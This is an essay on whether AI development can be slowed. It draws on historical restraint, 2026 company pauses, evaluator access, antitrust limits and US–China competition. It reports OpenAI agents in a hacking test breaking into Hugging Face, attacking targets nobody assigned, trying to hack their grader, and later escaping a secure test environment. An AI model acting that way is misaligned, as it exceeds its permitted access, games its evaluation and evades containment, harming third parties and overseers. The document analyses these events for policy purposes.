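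But some abandoned technologies would never have worked, or wouldn't have been worth the money. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and very expensive. Electric cars lost to gasoline ones in the early 20th century, which Maas attributes to a taste for touring and an image of masculinity, but their batteries were also poor. In England, people left mechanised sawmills unbuilt for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, not because they had decided to hold the technology back.

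An invented example shows how these errors can offset each other. Suppose people seriously considered 100 technologies, built 60 and dropped 40. If historians know of 54 that were built and only 10 that were dropped, they would put the rate of restraint at 16% instead of 40%. But if 30 of the 40 would have failed anyway, people held back only 10 of the 70 that would have worked, or 14%. The historians' estimate would be nearly right by luck, and with other numbers it could be far too high or too low.

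Successful cheating also leaves few records. If defectors had not exposed violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, historians might now count it as a triumph. No human clone is known, which is good evidence that human cloning is rare but doesn't prove that nobody has tried.

### Where AI fits

AI that could do most jobs is one of the hard cases, because it offers a large advantage and, for many uses, a quick one. Maas lists features that made it easier for a country or company to hold back alone: a long development path with no profitable product along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged these absent or weaker for AI. That is still true of the first two, since companies earn money from each new model and several of them compete. Public aversion has grown, but people don't yet see building frontier AI as being as shameful as secretly infecting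 patients.

Other conditions are more favorable to restraint. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and they depend on chips that very few factories can make. People can also keep using existing models for some of what more capable ones might do. Nuclear weapons are probably the closest historical match, which suggests that governments could limit how many developers have the most dangerous systems but would struggle to stop anyone from building them.

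Whether partial success is enough depends on how the danger grows. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies rose with the amount people built, so two nuclear power plants were about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could threaten everyone, the partial success that governments had with nuclear weapons would be inadequate. This is the best historical argument for a halt. But there is no historical example of the complete, lasting stop that the proposed superintelligence treaty would require, at least for a technology that so many powerful people want.

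A delay has better precedents. Heninger finds that most known worldwide pauses have lasted about 50 years, far longer than the few years that many advocates of slowing AI ask for. The paused technologies were generally less profitable than AI, so 50 years is too much to expect. A few years seems possible if the main rivals all accept the delay and can check on each other.

An agreement to limit AI wouldn't need perfect checks. Burr and Montford recount that during the debate over the test ban, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one, even if some cheating went undetected. His reasoning applies to AI only if no country could win the AI race outright by cheating undetected.

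The nuclear test ban's negotiators succeeded when they stopped trying to ban all tests and chose a limit that each side could check from outside. A similar limit for AI might be a cap on the largest training runs. But the superpowers responded to the ban by moving their tests underground, and developers under a cap would likewise put more effort into whatever it left out, such as better training methods.

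## Whether AI developers can slow down together, and the attempt of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Harris had hoped for this kind of shared admission. What they did next is the best evidence so far on whether today's developers can choose to slow down while competing.

### Three steps, only one of them binding

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. Amodei was also alarmed by a July incident in which OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack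 and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

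His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

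Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down. An evaluator based at Anthropic can report that the company is training models quickly, but can't make it slow down. Amodei values the evaluators because they could verify later promises about pace, so starting with them makes sense if those promises are eventually made.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls it rare for competing labs to agree on something so critical, but adds that other forces are still pushing for acceleration. The endorsements are weak evidence of restraint, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would want everyone to slow down and would still race once the others had.

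### Whether rivals may agree on a pace

An agreement between AI companies to release better models later may break competition law, even if its purpose is safety. Shopkeepers face the same problem if they agree among themselves to close on Sundays, although a law can require every shop to close. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

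The first lawsuit came within a week. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The suit shows that the legal risk is real, but it doesn't show that the subscribers are right, because rivals can say similar things in public without having agreed to anything.

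Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and discuss how to structure safety talks without one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

The critics are right that most safety work needs no exemption, and Amodei is right that agreements on pace do need one. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents escaped from a test, neither company sells less as a result, and regulators could probably approve such exchanges in advance. But if the two agree not to train a larger model before March, they limit what customers can buy. Exempting such agreements would carry its own danger, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily settle on terms that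 suit the largest of them.

Congress could avoid the problem by setting the pace of development in law, because companies wouldn't then need to agree with each other. A company can also slow down on its own without permission.

### The pauses and the releases

OpenAI had already started slowing down before Amodei's essay. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that, for the models closest to release, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, while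 smaller ones continued.

Despite OpenAI's improvements, agents got out of a secure test environment again in September, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI said on October 23 that it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

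By mid-November both companies were selling new flagship models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

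Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The company is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including some senior leaders of its research on more capable models. Whenever it trains a model more advanced than any before, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop better ones.

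Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses because no accident forced it. OpenAI's agents kept escaping, so it had to repair its test environment whatever its rivals did.

A real slowdown should show up in slower progress and lost revenue. Outsiders should be able to confirm it, and rivals should not take the lead.

### Whether progress has slowed

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is almost half its lead. But he wants an extra year or two for alignment research, and it would take almost nine six-week delays to add up to one year.

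A company that pauses can also make up the lost time. If AI makes research 50% faster than before, a company that stops for six weeks is back on its old schedule 12 weeks after it restarts. The better measure of a slowdown is how capable the best models are at a given date, and by that measure there is little sign of one yet. In November OpenAI estimated that, of the research tasks its agents were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, they had completed 46% unaided, up from 23% in March. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in the autumn that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

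The 14-day wait slows the process that worries Amodei most. Suppose a new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the old one, and they need 90 days with it to build the next. During a 14-day wait they keep using the old model and do work that would take seven days with the new one. The next model therefore takes 97 days instead of 90. In general, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days if the new model makes research *s* times as fast.

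Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei also proposes a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days on AI self-improvement. The table shows how many days each generation would lose if the legal restriction worked like Anthropic's own.

| Length of wait | New model makes research 10% faster | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 | 7 | 11 |
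| 60 days | 5 | 30 | 45 |
| 90 days | 8 | 45 | 68 |

The rule slows a company most when AI is improving AI quickly, and it hardly affects a company whose progress comes from more chips or from its researchers' own ideas. A lawmaker who doubts that self-improvement will ever be rapid could therefore accept it without giving up much. But inspectors would have to know which model the researchers were using each day, so the rule depends on what access evaluators have.

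OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on the limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. They suggest tracking progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, and better models have lower perplexity.

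Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is right that the limits are not fixed, since OpenAI describes them as "evolving" and would raise them as safeguards improve. But they could still delay a dangerous model if someone other than OpenAI decided when the safeguards were good enough. Perplexity would also be an awkward basis for the rule, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it any better at predicting text.

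### What the slowdown has cost

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but more committed to his commercial ambitions than to his concern. When the first essay appeared, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares based on a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company clearly benefits if everyone slows down, because it keeps its lead. Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the share sale.

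Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It announced the training delay 11 days later. A reputation for caution could no longer raise the price Anthropic got for those shares, so the delay is hard to explain as a sales pitch to the investors who bought them. Caution may still attract customers and staff.

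*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents that attraction as the point of the company. In Amodei's "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a safety practice, good candidates join because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then take an interest in the practice too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which draws its rivals into that race. Amodei concedes that a company can set a good example from second place. If Anthropic's best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are, the benefit of spreading them doesn't justify also racing to superintelligence.

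Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does. The pause on general releases is the most direct sacrifice so far, because a company can't earn money from a model it doesn't sell, although customers could already buy Fable 5.2. Delaying pretraining doesn't reduce revenue until the next model would have gone on sale. Anthropic now has to publish its accounts, so investors may eventually see how much it gave up.

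### Who checks

Amodei defends outside evaluators by admitting a weakness in Anthropic's own reporting. The company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but, he writes, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singles out this passage as the most revealing in the essay. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

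Karpf objects that bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects a relationship closer to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills who sits in the same office and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to offend a future employer.

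Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR, the evaluation group Amodei names as an example, has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. It agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's willingness to publish that criticism suggests that it is more independent than Gyges implies. But METR based part of its judgment on examples that the public version leaves out, so readers can't check all of it, and METR has no legal power to act on what it finds.

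Amodei's November proposals answer some of these objections. He repeats his June call for mandatory outside testing, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further and companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. These proposals are stricter than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. Whether his criticism is still fair depends on whether the company's lobbyists now promote the November proposals or the October draft.

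The delay also needs checking, because the news reports all rely on Amodei's essay for it and an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. He says embedded evaluators have begun work at the company. They could look at the earlier schedule and publish what they find, which would be an easy and useful test of how free they are to report.

### Whether rivals take the lead instead

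If one company stops for six weeks and another uses the time to overtake it, the world gets the same AI at nearly the same time, and the more cautious company loses influence. It is too early to know whether this will happen, because Anthropic's delay lasts at least until January. The first sign is discouraging. Constantin notes that the day before Anthropic announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

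One law could cover all American companies, but China is a harder case. Amodei gives it as one reason he considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *America First* questions whether China is an obstacle at all. The essay claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model. If so, perhaps the country could slow down by itself.

The democracies have a large lead over China in computing power, which Anthropic attributes to American export controls as well as innovation. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Huawei's chips are already useful for running finished models, and DeepSeek said in December that they handle a substantial part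 of the traffic for one of its models.

Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers abroad. Since November 19, an American rule has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to chips abroad.

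Distillation also narrows the gap. A developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters quotes an American official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

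Whether the United States can slow down alone depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distilling American models. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. If Chinese developers rely on it heavily, they would catch up during an American slowdown and then slow down too, because they would have nothing better to copy. If they rely mostly on their own research, they would take the lead. The evidence fits a mixture of the two, in which a short American delay is fairly safe and a long one is risky.

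MIRI's researchers think the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. A six-week delay would use less than a quarter of that time. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment would take more than the full six months, unless export controls slow China as well or China agrees to slow down. Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead would be just enough to cover that extra year or two.

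Amodei therefore wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips. Before a September meeting between the two governments, the Center for American Progress urged them to share their fears about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the pace of its development. It did not expect a treaty but thought that not trying would be more foolish. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for taking steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

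A hotline could help each government learn of the other's accidents, but it doesn't limit how fast either develops AI. Chinese leaders may also see little reason to accept a limit while Washington tightens the chip controls that keep them behind. Washington could offer to loosen those controls, for example by allowing China more chips in return for inspections of the data centers that use them. The United States would then give up part of the lead that makes it safer to slow down, and would have to rely on the inspections instead.
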